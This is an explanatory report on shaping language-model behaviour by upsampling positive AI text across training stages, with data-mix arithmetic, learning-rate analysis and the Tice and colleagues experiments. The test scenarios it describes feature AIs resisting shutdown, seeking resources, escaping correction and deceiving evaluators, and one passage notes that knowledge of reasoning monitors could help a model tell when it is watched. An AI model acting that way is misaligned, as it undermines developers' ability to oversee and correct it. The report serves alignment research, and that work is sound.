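# Upsampling positive AI text in pretraining, annealing and midtraining

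## Training stages, data mixes and what upsampling means

Upsampling positive AI text is a way to shape a language model's behavior by changing its training data. Positive AI text includes stories, reports and articles that show AI systems acting well, and documents that explain how an AI should behave and why. Upsampling a kind of text means giving it a larger share of the training data than it would naturally have, either by adding new documents or by repeating old ones. Developers who do this hope the model will come to expect itself to behave as the text describes. There are few direct experiments, nearly all from 2026, so much of the practical guidance comes from work on other kinds of data, mostly mathematics and code.

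### From raw text to an assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this process over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of general text. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not consistently act as an assistant.

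Few developers publish a whole training run in detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and its university partners. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a separate stage of 100 billion tokens, kept the same next-token objective but used a more selective mix, heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering. A further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens extended the length of text the model could handle. Post-training then turned the base model into assistants through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the whole process took about 56 days, including roughly a day and a half of midtraining. A team that wants to test a new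 kind of data can therefore repeat midtraining far more easily than pretraining.

Annealing is the final phase of a training run, when the learning rate falls towards zero and the model often trains on higher-quality data. Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a base model after its planned stages. In both cases, developers often mix in earlier or general training data, called replay, so that the model does not lose what it has already learned.

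### Where one stage ends and the next begins

These definitions are less clear-cut in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes development in stages but notes that they often overlap. The term "midtraining" is also recent. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Developers have since used it differently. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found one team using it for adding multilingual and long-context data, another for a transitional period of controlled shifts in the data, and a third for annealing combined with a new data mix.

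Annealing and midtraining overlap the most. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining as a series of annealing-style phases, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) calls it "an intermediate annealing stage". The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents a run in which the two coincided, with midtraining on about 100 billion tokens while the learning rate fell linearly. Midtraining also overlaps with post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining mix contains instruction data and worked reasoning traces, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage that reuses a pretraining mix but adds fine-tuning data for agents.

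Experiments on positive AI text also use "midtraining" for stages of very different sizes. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which reports on models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch, uses the word for a stage of 50 billion tokens. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) uses it for about 340 million tokens.

| Training run | Main pretraining | Later stage, under its developers' or reviewers' name | Contents of the later stage | Described by |
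|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 15 trillion tokens in all | Annealing, the final 40 million tokens | More of the highest-quality sources | Mo and colleagues |
| Apple Foundation Model | 6.3 trillion | Annealing, 1 trillion | Less low-quality web text, more code and mathematics | Mo and colleagues |
| Phi-4 | About 10 trillion | Midtraining, 250 billion | Long documents plus data from earlier stages | Mo and colleagues |
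| Olmo 3 | Up to 5.9 trillion | Midtraining, 100 billion | Mathematics, code, questions and answers, filtered web text | Ettinger and colleagues |
| 6.9-billion-parameter models | 500 billion | Midtraining, 50 billion | Long documents, high-quality web text, multiple-choice questions | Tice and colleagues |
| Model similar to o4-mini | Standard pretraining, size not given | Midtraining, about 340 million | Only synthetic documents about AI behaviour | OpenAI |

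*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) proposes a clearer distinction between midtraining and continued pretraining. Its working definition of midtraining is an intermediate phase that keeps some general pretraining data in the mix. Continued pretraining is the limiting case in which general data has a weight of zero. These definitions reverse the labels used in the two experiments on AI text. OpenAI's midtraining contained no general data, so it would count as continued pretraining. Tice and colleagues also ran a variant that they call continued pretraining, with one billion extra tokens after midtraining, but half of those tokens were replay, so it would count as midtraining. A stage's position in the run, its length and the rest of its mix are therefore much more useful for comparing results than its name.

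### Mixture weights and epochs

A source's mixture weight is its share of the tokens in a training stage. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish the data pool, everything they collected and cleaned, from the data mix, the tokens the model trained on. Their midtraining pool held about 2.2 trillion tokens, but the mix held only 100 billion. Within the mix, filtered web pages had the largest weight at 22.5%, a collection of synthetic mathematics had 10.7%, and the smallest source, a synthetic reasoning dataset called Program-Verifiable, had 0.16%. Several sources had weights close to 1%, so positive AI text that made up 1% of a midtraining stage would be a source of ordinary size.

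Weights matter because training averages the prediction error over tokens. If L₁ is the average error on the first source, L₂ on the second, and so on, then the quantity that training reduces is

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

where each w is a mixture weight and the weights sum to one. A source at 1% supplies one hundredth of that sum. It does not follow that the source accounts for one hundredth of the change in the model, since text that the model already predicts well produces only small adjustments, and the learning rate differs from one part of the run to another.

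An epoch is one full pass over a set of documents. The number of epochs follows from the weight, the length of the stage and the size of the source:

epochs = (mixture weight × tokens in the stage) / unique tokens in the source

In a run of 500 billion tokens, a source with a weight of 1% fills 5 billion tokens. The model trains on each document once if the source has 5 billion unique tokens, and ten times if it has 500 million. The weight and the total are the same in both cases, so a statement of dose needs to include unique tokens, total tokens and mixture weight.

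The same arithmetic applies to real mixes. Olmo 3 reused a synthetic mathematics collection of 10.7 billion tokens from the previous generation, OLMo 2. In OLMo 2's 50-billion-token midtraining mix, as *OLMo-Detect* reproduces it, the collection had a weight of 20.8%, or 10.4 billion tokens, which is about one epoch. Olmo 3 also used it for one epoch, but in a stage twice as long, so its weight fell to 10.7%.

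The formula also gives the maximum weight a small source can reach when the number of epochs is limited. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any pretraining source more than about four to seven times. If a developer has 500 million tokens of positive AI text and accepts seven passes, that makes 3.5 billion tokens, which is 3.5% of a 100-billion-token midtraining stage but less than 0.06% of a 6-trillion-token pretraining run. To reach 1% of that pretraining run within seven passes, the developer would need more than 8.5 billion unique tokens.

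Developers often choose the weights in a data mix by judgement. Tu and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers gave 30% to new datasets and kept 70% for the default blend. The Olmo 3 team searched more systematically. They trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix, fitted a regression to predict performance on each task from the weights, and then looked for the mix with the best predicted average. For midtraining they ran "microanneals", short annealing runs on 5 billion tokens of a candidate source and 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared each with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Both procedures select for scores in areas such as mathematics, code and question-answering. Positive AI text has a different purpose, so a search of this kind would give it little or no weight unless someone added a test of behaviour to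 the targets.

### Repeating, writing and removing

The easiest way to raise a weight is to repeat documents. Ettinger and colleagues did this with web pages ranked by quality within each topic. In their illustrated example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. Selective repetition like this gave better results than keeping the best quarter and using each page once when good data was scarce. But repetition adds no new content, and its drawbacks grow with the number of passes.

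Writing new documents raises the weight without raising the number of epochs. For one mathematics source, the Olmo 3 team started from 7,500 existing problems, had a model generate 100 similar ones for each, and added solutions in code and in conversational English, which came to 1.14 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues also used language models to write their positive AI text. The epoch count can understate the repetition in such a corpus, because unique tokens measure distinct text, not distinct ideas. Their corpus has about 2,815 documents about well-behaved AI systems for each of 2,671 test scenarios, so a single pass still shows the model each basic situation thousands of times in different words.

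A developer can also raise a source's weight by removing other text. If a source fills 5 billion tokens of a 500-billion-token mix, removing 100 billion tokens of other material raises its weight from 1% to 1.25% without any upsampling. Usually, though, the developer wants to keep the run at its planned length and has to fill the gap. Tice and colleagues filtered out most text about AI, then sampled again from the remaining 453.5 billion unique tokens to reach 500 billion. Removing stories about treacherous AI hardly changes the share of positive AI text in the whole corpus, but it can greatly increase its share of the text about AI. If a model's predictions about AI systems depend on that narrower share, removal may have a larger effect than the change in mixture weights suggests.

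### Why add positive AI text at all

The case for upsampling positive AI text rests on out-of-context learning, in which models absorb statements from their training text and can apply them in quite different settings. A base model trained on many descriptions of AI systems learns to predict how an AI will behave, and those predictions may shape its answers when a developer sets it to answer as an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues call this the alignment prior, meaning the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it acts as a particular persona. Training corpora contain plenty of fictional AI villains and technical writing about systems that deceive their makers. Adding more text in which AI systems behave well might improve the prior before post-training begins.

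The underlying worry got its name from *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), an essay by Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout. Turner argued that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about powerful models with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals itself. Some readers replied that a sufficiently capable system would work out deception on its own, whatever its training data left out. Turner answered that text asserting that AIs deceive could still make a model more inclined to deceive, even if it would have learned about deception anyway. He added a notice that the place to intervene is AI training, and that people who are pessimistic about AI should keep saying so.

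Researchers still disagree about how strong the effect is. Turner himself, in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, called self-fulfilling misalignment still "pretty hypothetical". Tice and colleagues report direct evidence for it in models they trained from scratch, whereas OpenAI found that the influence of such documents faded in tests that looked less like the documents.

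### What a schedule has to settle

A developer who adds positive AI text must choose how much to add, at which stage, and how many times to repeat it, but these choices are not independent. For a corpus of a given size, the stage and the mixture weight determine the number of repetitions, or epochs. The only ways to reduce that number are to lower the weight, shorten the stage or write more documents.

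A schedule's success depends on how the model behaves after post-training and on its general capability. Behavior is measured after post-training because users interact with the assistant, not the base model. Researchers usually report it as a misalignment rate, the share of test cases in which the model takes the misaligned action. The rate means little unless the test is named. General capability is whether the model still answers questions, reasons and does arithmetic as well as it would have if the upsampled tokens had been replaced with other data.

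## What one per cent of positive AI text did to models trained from scratch

Tice and colleagues trained several models from scratch on nearly the same data, varying the text about AI systems. They then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The model without any added text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model whose data included about 1% positive AI text from the start of training.

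### Four versions of one training run

Every model went through the same 500 billion tokens of pretraining, on a public collection of cleaned web pages called DCLM, and the same 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Tice and colleagues included one billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining to teach the models the format of the test. A complete run, including post-training, took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly $35,000 at the hourly price they assume, so they could afford only one run for each version.

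The unfiltered model trained on this data unchanged. The filtered model trained on the same data, but with repeats of other pages in place of documents that matched a list of AI-related terms. The other two models trained on all the natural text plus synthetic documents, which added 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, about 1% of each stage. These documents were about AI systems that misbehave for one model and AI systems that behave well for the other.

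### The questions and the documents

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote the 4,174 test questions. Tice and colleagues gave it texts about AI risk and asked for scenarios that reflected the dangers in each. The 2,671 questions in the article set draw on blog posts from Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research, essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, podcast transcripts, and *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress. The 1,503 questions in the textbook set draw on the ten chapters of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* by Dan Hendrycks.

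Every question has two options. The misaligned one is meant to tempt an AI with almost any goal, because it helps the AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or escape correction. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or loyal to the AI's own values while deceiving its evaluators.

Because these are base models, the test relies on text completion. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI, describes the scenario, lists the options as A and B, and stops where the answer letter should come. Each question appears in eight versions: four slightly different wordings, each with the options in both orders. The misalignment rate is the average over all eight.

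The synthetic documents were based only on the article questions, which make up 64% of the test. For each question, a language model received the scenario, the action the AI took, the action it did not take and a few topics. It then wrote a document in an assigned form, such as a research paper, a news article, a lecture transcript, a textbook chapter, a passage of science fiction or a film summary. The document had to paraphrase the two actions and explain why the AI took one and would not take the other. Swapping the two actions produced a document about a misaligned AI from the same scenario.

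The resulting texts are closer to case studies than to ordinary journalism or fiction. In one news article, an invented laboratory reports that its AI chose to make its reasoning easier for people to follow rather than protect its own autonomy. One film summary interrupts the plot to list the reasons for the AI's decision in bullet points.

### What the base models chose

The table shows the share of questions on which each base model chose the misaligned action. It includes a fifth model, trained with both filtering and positive AI text.

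| Base model | Article questions (source of the documents) | Textbook questions (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned-AI text | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Unfiltered, with positive AI text | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered, with positive AI text | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Positive AI text lowered the rate by about 36 percentage points on the article questions and by 34 points on the textbook questions, for which nobody had written any documents. Misaligned-AI text raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook questions.

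These figures come from the February 2026 revision of the paper. The abstract at ICML, the machine-learning conference that later accepted it, repeats the fall from 45% to 9%. An earlier draft, which Tice and colleagues posted on the Alignment Forum in December 2025, reported a fall from 41% to 4%, but in that version they added the positive text only during midtraining, to a model that had already been trained on filtered data.

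The paper's standard errors are 2 points or less, but they only measure how much the answers vary across the eight versions of the prompt, not how much they would vary if someone trained the same model again with a different random seed. Tice and colleagues cite other research in which language models trained with different seeds developed in similar ways. A gap of 36 points is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but the 6-point rise from misaligned-AI text is much less certain.

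### What a two-option test can detect

The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would produce on a two-option test. Its 40% on the textbook questions could come from guessing on 80% of them and choosing the aligned action on the rest. Always picking the first option would also give 50%, because every question appears in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias of all the base models. An average near 50% could also come from firm aligned choices on some questions and firm misaligned choices on others. The baseline therefore does not establish that ordinary web text gives a model a settled preference for misbehaviour.

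The 9% is easier to interpret because guessing cannot produce it. The model with positive AI text distinguished the two kinds of action and consistently chose the aligned one. Part of the improvement may come from giving the model a good expectation of AI behaviour where it would otherwise have had no clear one, rather than from correcting a bad one. That would still be useful before post-training.

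The 51% rate for the model with misaligned-AI text is harder to explain. It is what guessing would give, although the test can produce higher rates, as it did when Tice and colleagues added such text only late in training. The model's rate also dropped substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, about 8.4 billion tokens, while the share of misaligned-AI documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no clear explanation for the drop. The multiple-choice data entered the mix at the same point, so some of the drop may reflect a change in how the model handled the test format.

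Tice and colleagues checked the questions in two ways. First, they gave the questions to GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. Second, they fine-tuned their own models on harmful medical, financial and sporting advice, which is known to make models misbehave more widely, and the misalignment rates on the test went up.

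So the labels are mostly clear, and the test responds to at least one other kind of misalignment. A few questions are debatable. In one, the choice labelled aligned is to share safety information through a channel the AI isn't authorized to use.

The larger limitation is that choosing a letter is very different from acting. Each scenario lasts one turn, states the dilemma openly and offers the good action as one of two choices. An AI agent at work may have to notice the dilemma by itself during a long task, with tools that let it do damage. Models of 6.9 billion parameters were too weak for such tests, and Tice and colleagues present their results as a measure of inclination rather than of what a model would do.

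### Thousands of documents for each scenario

The whole synthetic corpus has 14.9 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, divided almost equally between well-behaved and misbehaving AI systems. From these totals it is possible to estimate how often the model met the same text:

- 11 billion tokens / 14.9 million documents ≈ 740 tokens per document
- 2,671 scenarios × 2,815 positive documents ≈ 7.5 million positive documents
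- 7.5 million documents × 740 tokens ≈ 5.5 billion tokens of positive text

The model trained on 5 billion tokens of positive text in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, which also adds up to 5.5 billion. These published totals suggest about one epoch across the two stages, assuming that positive and misaligned documents are about the same length and that midtraining did not reuse documents from pretraining. If it did, the model saw some documents twice and others not at all.

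Even in a single epoch, the model saw about two million tokens on each scenario, and every document on a given scenario reached the same decision, usually for similar reasons. A developer who used the same 1% weight and single epoch but wrote about a hundred times as many scenarios would be running a different experiment.

Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate roughly one billion tokens with commercial models. At that rate, 5.5 billion tokens of positive text would cost around $2,750, less than a tenth of the price of the training run.

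In the main comparison, every upsampled model that received its text from the start had that text weighted at about 1% in both stages, so the comparison cannot show whether 0.1% would have done nearly as well or whether 5% would have done better.

### From description to choice

The documents mostly describe some AI from the outside and explain its reasons at length, whereas the test addresses the model as "you" and requires a single-letter answer. Tice and colleagues attribute the transfer between them to out-of-context learning.

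On this account, the model learns from the documents to predict that an AI under pressure will report a fault or accept a correction. This prediction applies in the test because the prompt describes the model as an AI. The model has already learned from the multiple-choice data that a letter can stand for an option, so the letter beside the aligned action becomes the more probable continuation.

The improvement could also come from simple recall. After more than 2,800 documents about one scenario, a model could know how that scenario ends without having learned anything about AI systems in general. The textbook questions were included to test for this, and the improvement on them was almost as large, which recall of individual scenarios cannot explain.

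However, the textbook questions still closely resemble the article questions. The same model wrote both sets in the same format, and both deal with deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight. In many of the aligned options in both sets, the AI tells its developers or operators about a problem and accepts some disadvantage to itself. A model that had learned only this pattern from the documents would do well on both sets. The pattern is useful, but showing that the model had acquired a generally good character would require questions less similar to the documents.

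Tice and colleagues also ran a more distant test, a set of about 8,000 personality questions, such as whether it would be acceptable to destroy somebody's business in revenge. Positive AI text lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which is consistent with a broader effect, but it hardly changed the five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Strangely, the model with the lowest scores on the undesirable traits was trained on filtered data combined with misaligned-AI text, so the personality scores are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

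The type of positive AI text turned out to matter a great deal. In a separate experiment, they added two kinds of fiction to midtraining on filtered data:

- Older novels and stories, rewritten to include a kind and reliable AI. *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, gained a cheerful AI companion. This set had 5,219 texts and 881 million tokens, or about 169,000 tokens per text.
- New stories about a virtuous being whose name was a token invented for the purpose. This set had 28,872 stories and 346 million tokens, or about 12,000 tokens per story.

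Both did far worse than the scenario documents on the misalignment questions. But when the prompt told the model that it was the virtuous being from the stories, the model trained on those stories gave misaligned answers at a lower rate than the unfiltered model. This suggests that a developer can attach good expectations to a new name.

Tice and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The scenario documents resemble the test questions, and nearly all of their text concerns an AI's decision, while most of a novel is about plot, scenery and other characters. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Either way, the fall from 45% to 9% came from short, explicit, repetitive documents on AI safety dilemmas, and a developer should not expect the same from 1% of uplifting fiction.

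### Adding text compared with removing it

Filtering lowered the misalignment rate on the article questions by 14 points, and adding positive text lowered it by 36. When the positive text was already included, filtering lowered the rate by only 5 more points on the article questions and 2 on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples matters more than removing bad ones, and that the small extra gain does not justify filtering a whole corpus.

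One possible reason is that the two methods teach different things. The positive documents often describe a tempting misaligned action and explain why the AI rejects it. A model trained on filtered data has seen very little about how AI systems behave in such situations, well or badly, so it has little to base a choice on. The personality test offers some support for this, since the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues also see a parallel in research on toxic language, where some exposure to toxic text in pretraining helped models recognize it and made it easier to train them not to produce it.

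But the comparison favoured the added documents, which addressed the same scenarios as the article set and the same kinds of dilemma as the textbook set. The filter was broad, removing neutral and favourable writing about AI along with the hostile kind, and a good deal of text unrelated to AI. A fairer comparison would compare a precise filter for stories of AI misbehaviour with positive text written without reference to the test.

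The filter matched words. It removed any document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "Skynet", "LLM" or "transformer". It also removed documents containing both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word from a list of negative or suspicious terms, which ranged from "kills" to "goals". The two words did not have to be near each other or have any connection.

This filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but the share of the corpus that discusses AI is probably well below that. Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all of 230 sample documents about AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. They accepted many false positives as a result, including articles on biology, software and military affairs. Another flagged document is part of a podcast transcript that consists mainly of an advertisement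 for a networking course, followed by a remark about a second intelligent species. The 9.30% figure also doesn't show how much of the text about AI is negative.

The false alarms also make the evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment harder to interpret. Because of them, the filtered model lost a large amount of ordinary scientific and technical writing and trained on extra copies of other pages instead. This did no obvious damage, since its average score on general benchmarks stayed within about a point of the unfiltered model's. But some of the 14-point fall could come from these changes rather than from the absence of stories about dangerous AI. The result for positive text does not have this problem, because that model kept all of its natural data.

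Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering when the concern is dangerous knowledge rather than bad examples of AI behaviour. For instance, a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching, and no amount of positive AI text would remove that information.

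## Why text seen late in training can count for more

Tice and colleagues kept positive AI text at about the same weight throughout training for the model whose misalignment rate they reduced to 9%. Developers usually save scarce data for the last part of a run instead. This can help because a model forgets some of what it learned early, but the learning rate is lowest at the end, which is a reason to place the text earlier.

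### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

Most training runs begin with a warmup, a short period in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. In a cosine schedule, it then falls along half a cosine wave until the run ends. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, write the rate at step t as

η(t) = η_max × [(1 + α)/2 + (1 − α)/2 × cos(πt/T)]

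where η_max is the peak rate, T is the total number of steps and α is the final rate as a fraction of the peak. A common value of α is 0.1. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, found that a straight-line decline to zero works better. With that schedule, a model of 610 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a decline to a tenth of the peak.

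A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in a final phase, often the last tenth. This suits experiments with late data, because a developer can save a copy of the model during the stable phase and anneal from that copy several times, each time on a different data mix.

The learning-rate schedule makes little difference if the data stays the same. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on a family of small language models, compares three schedules that all ended at nearly the same loss. The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) run had a higher loss during its stable phase, then improved rapidly once the decay began. Large updates move the model towards better predictions but also carry random noise from the documents in each batch, and this noise averages out as the decay makes the updates smaller.

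### What one batch leaves behind

A batch is the text that the model processes for a single update. Suppose B measures some behaviour, such as the log-probability that the model gives to an aligned answer. To a first approximation, one update changes it by

change in B ≈ η × a

where η is the learning rate and a is the alignment between the batch and the behaviour. In mathematical terms, a is −∇B · g, where g is the gradient of the model's prediction error on the batch and ∇B is the gradient of the behaviour. If the adjustment that improves the model's predictions on the batch also raises B, a is positive. If the two have nothing to do with each other, a is close to zero. A batch with a negative a lowers B, so later text can undo what earlier text achieved.

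There is a further source of erosion. AdamW, the usual algorithm for updating language models, shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, a feature called weight decay. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use a formula for the weight that the update at step i keeps in the final model:

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1}λ) × (1 − η_{i+2}λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

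Here λ is the weight decay strength. The first factor is larger when the learning rate is high, and the remaining factors shrink the contribution at each later step.

As an example, take a run of 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. Under WSD, the rate stays at its peak until step 90,000 and then falls in a straight line to zero. Under cosine, it falls to a tenth of the peak. Ignoring warmup, and assuming that every batch is equally well aligned with the behaviour, the formula gives these weights, scaled so that a full-rate update with nothing after it would count as 1:

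| Step at which the model sees the batch | WSD: learning rate, relative to peak | WSD: share that survives | WSD: final weight | Cosine: final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 90,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 95,000 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 99,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 99,900 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

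Under WSD, the batch at step 95,000 has six times the final weight of the batch at step 10,000, even though the learning rate has fallen to half its peak. Almost none of the batch at step 99,900 is forgotten, but the learning rate is so low by then that it has only about an eighth of the weight of the batch at step 10,000. A batch has the most weight just before the decay begins. Under cosine, the batch at step 10,000 has twice the weight of the batch at step 90,000.

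The table understates forgetting because it includes only the shrinkage from weight decay. The other parameters also change as training continues, so an early adjustment may no longer help. Bergsma and colleagues allow for this by estimating retention as the square root of c multiplied by tᵐ, where t is the fraction of the run completed when the batch arrives and m is a fitted exponent. Even with m set to 1 for illustration, estimated retention on the cosine schedule is about six times as high for the batch at step 90,000 as for the batch at step 10,000.

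They tested this account by placing good data at different points in training. Each model had 610 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from a code-rich mix. For each schedule, they trained ten models, each with the code mix in a different tenth of the run, and measured the loss on text similar to the mix. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code was before the drop, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling afterward. When the learning rate declined steadily to zero, the best point according to their retention curve was slightly before the end. Late text therefore has an advantage only while the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn from it.

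### Saving scarce data for the end

Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, reported gains from domain upsampling, their term for giving small specialized datasets a larger share of the mix at the end of training. They did this partly to reduce costs, because a dataset's effect on difficult benchmarks shows up only in large training runs, which are expensive to repeat. A short final stage also limits the number of epochs over a small corpus.

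A model may also be better able to learn from some texts late in training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) resumed a run from checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and shifted ten percentage points of the mix towards examples that a reference model had learned at different times. The most useful examples were those the model was able to learn at that stage, and these changed as training went on.

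Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, give a more formal argument. In their simplified model, the final error has two parts. One shrinks as the number of updates grows. The other is accumulated noise, and noise from u units of training time before the end has a weight of

(u + 1)^−(2 − 1/β)

where β is greater than 1 and describes how quickly the features in the data decline in importance. Recent noise therefore does the most harm, so with a constant batch size the cleanest data belongs at the end. But if noise is the main obstacle and the developer adjusts the batch size optimally as well, the position of the clean data makes no difference in this model.

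Early attempts at annealing had mixed results. The developers of Llama 3 annealed their models on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems. This strongly improved the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter model. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's annealing lasted only about three updates and began at a learning rate of 0.0000008. The model could have retained hardly anything from those updates. It may also have had less to learn from such problems.

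OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter model used its high-quality mix for the last 5.7% of training, while another team that Bergsma and colleagues discuss got its best results by using one for the last 40%. The retention formula from Bergsma and colleagues fits both cases, because the optimizer settings and the length of the run change how long text keeps influencing the model after it is seen. A percentage that works in one run may therefore not work in another.

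The share of new data in the final mix varies too. *Zamba* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model annealed on 40% new data and 60% replay, with one pass over most of the new datasets and two over a few. *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, used 30% high-quality data and 70% web text over the last 10% of pretraining, while the learning rate fell to zero. Its developers chose this mix after trying several. Olmo 3's midtraining was much shorter, at under 2% of the length of pretraining, but web text made up a much smaller share of its data.

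The loss curve alone is not enough to tell whether such a stage is working. MiniLingua's developers attribute the sharp drop in its loss during the decay to the high-quality text being easier to predict. But a falling learning rate can cause a similar drop by itself, as the Index runs illustrate.

### When a falling learning rate wastes the best data

If the learning rate falls just as the best data arrives, the model may learn less from that data than it could have. The Index SLM developers raised the share of curated data over the last 10% of training under both WSD and cosine learning-rate schedules. Of the four combinations of schedule and data mix, WSD with the extra curated data had the best benchmark score, 38.10. Cosine scored slightly lower with the extra curated data than without it. The developers suspect that the model needs time to adapt to a new mix and that the learning rate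 at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for it to do so.

Luo and colleagues studied the conflict more closely with 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens of web text. They either shuffled the documents or sorted them from lowest to highest quality score. With a constant learning rate, sorting considerably reduced the loss on held-out high-quality text. Most of that advantage disappeared under WSD, and even more of it disappeared under cosine. Across eight benchmarks, models trained with WSD averaged 50.56% with shuffled data and 50.34% with sorted data.

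The paper's main remedy was to keep the learning rate constant and average the parameters of the last few checkpoints, which smooths out noise without making the updates smaller. With sorted data, this raised the benchmark average to 50.95%. It helped more in a two-stage run that imitated midtraining, where the average rose from 47.49% to 48.69%. A gentler decay also worked, and the best final rate for sorted data was about a third of the peak, compared with close to zero for shuffled data. These are modest gains from small models, but they show that a schedule tuned for shuffled data can be wrong for data saved until the end.

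*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) provides the most extensive evidence, from more than 250 runs. In the main experiment, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on a further 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. The researchers either concentrated the mathematics at the very end or started it earlier and mixed it with web text. Starting earlier gave the lower loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout those 21 billion tokens, but concentrating the mathematics at the end was better when the rate stayed constant. This difference may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether replaying earlier data helps or harms the new skill.

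They then kept the placement fixed and varied when the decay began. In all 19 sets of runs, the best decay occupied the last 10% to 40% of the period in which the model saw the new data. When the new data had a constant weight, the best decay took up the last 40% of that period for the ordinary model and the last 20% for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Replacing mathematics with code did not change the result for the mixture-of-experts model. In a 50-billion-token midtraining stage with a constant mix, the decay would therefore start 10 to 20 billion tokens before the end.

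Changing the batch size is another way around the conflict, because smaller batches produce more updates from the same number of tokens. Zhu and colleagues reduced the batch size when the better data was introduced, kept it low for most of midtraining, and raised it at the end to suppress noise. For a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model midtrained on 108 billion tokens, this improved average accuracy by 1.70 points over WSD and 2.98 points over cosine.

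### Restarting the learning rate

Annealing lowers a run's current learning rate. Midtraining often begins after the rate has already decayed in pretraining, so developers first raise it again, as Tice and colleagues did. The model makes large updates on the midtraining text at first, and smaller ones as the rate decays again.

The restart also weakens the effect of earlier text. In the numerical example, suppose the developer returns to the peak learning rate after step 100,000 and lowers it linearly over another 10,000 steps. Weight decay alone would then multiply the contribution of every earlier batch by 0.86, and conflicting updates could reduce it further. A batch at the start of the new stage would have a final weight of about 0.86, compared with 0.10 for a batch at the end of the original cosine run. Developers use replay to limit the loss of earlier learning.

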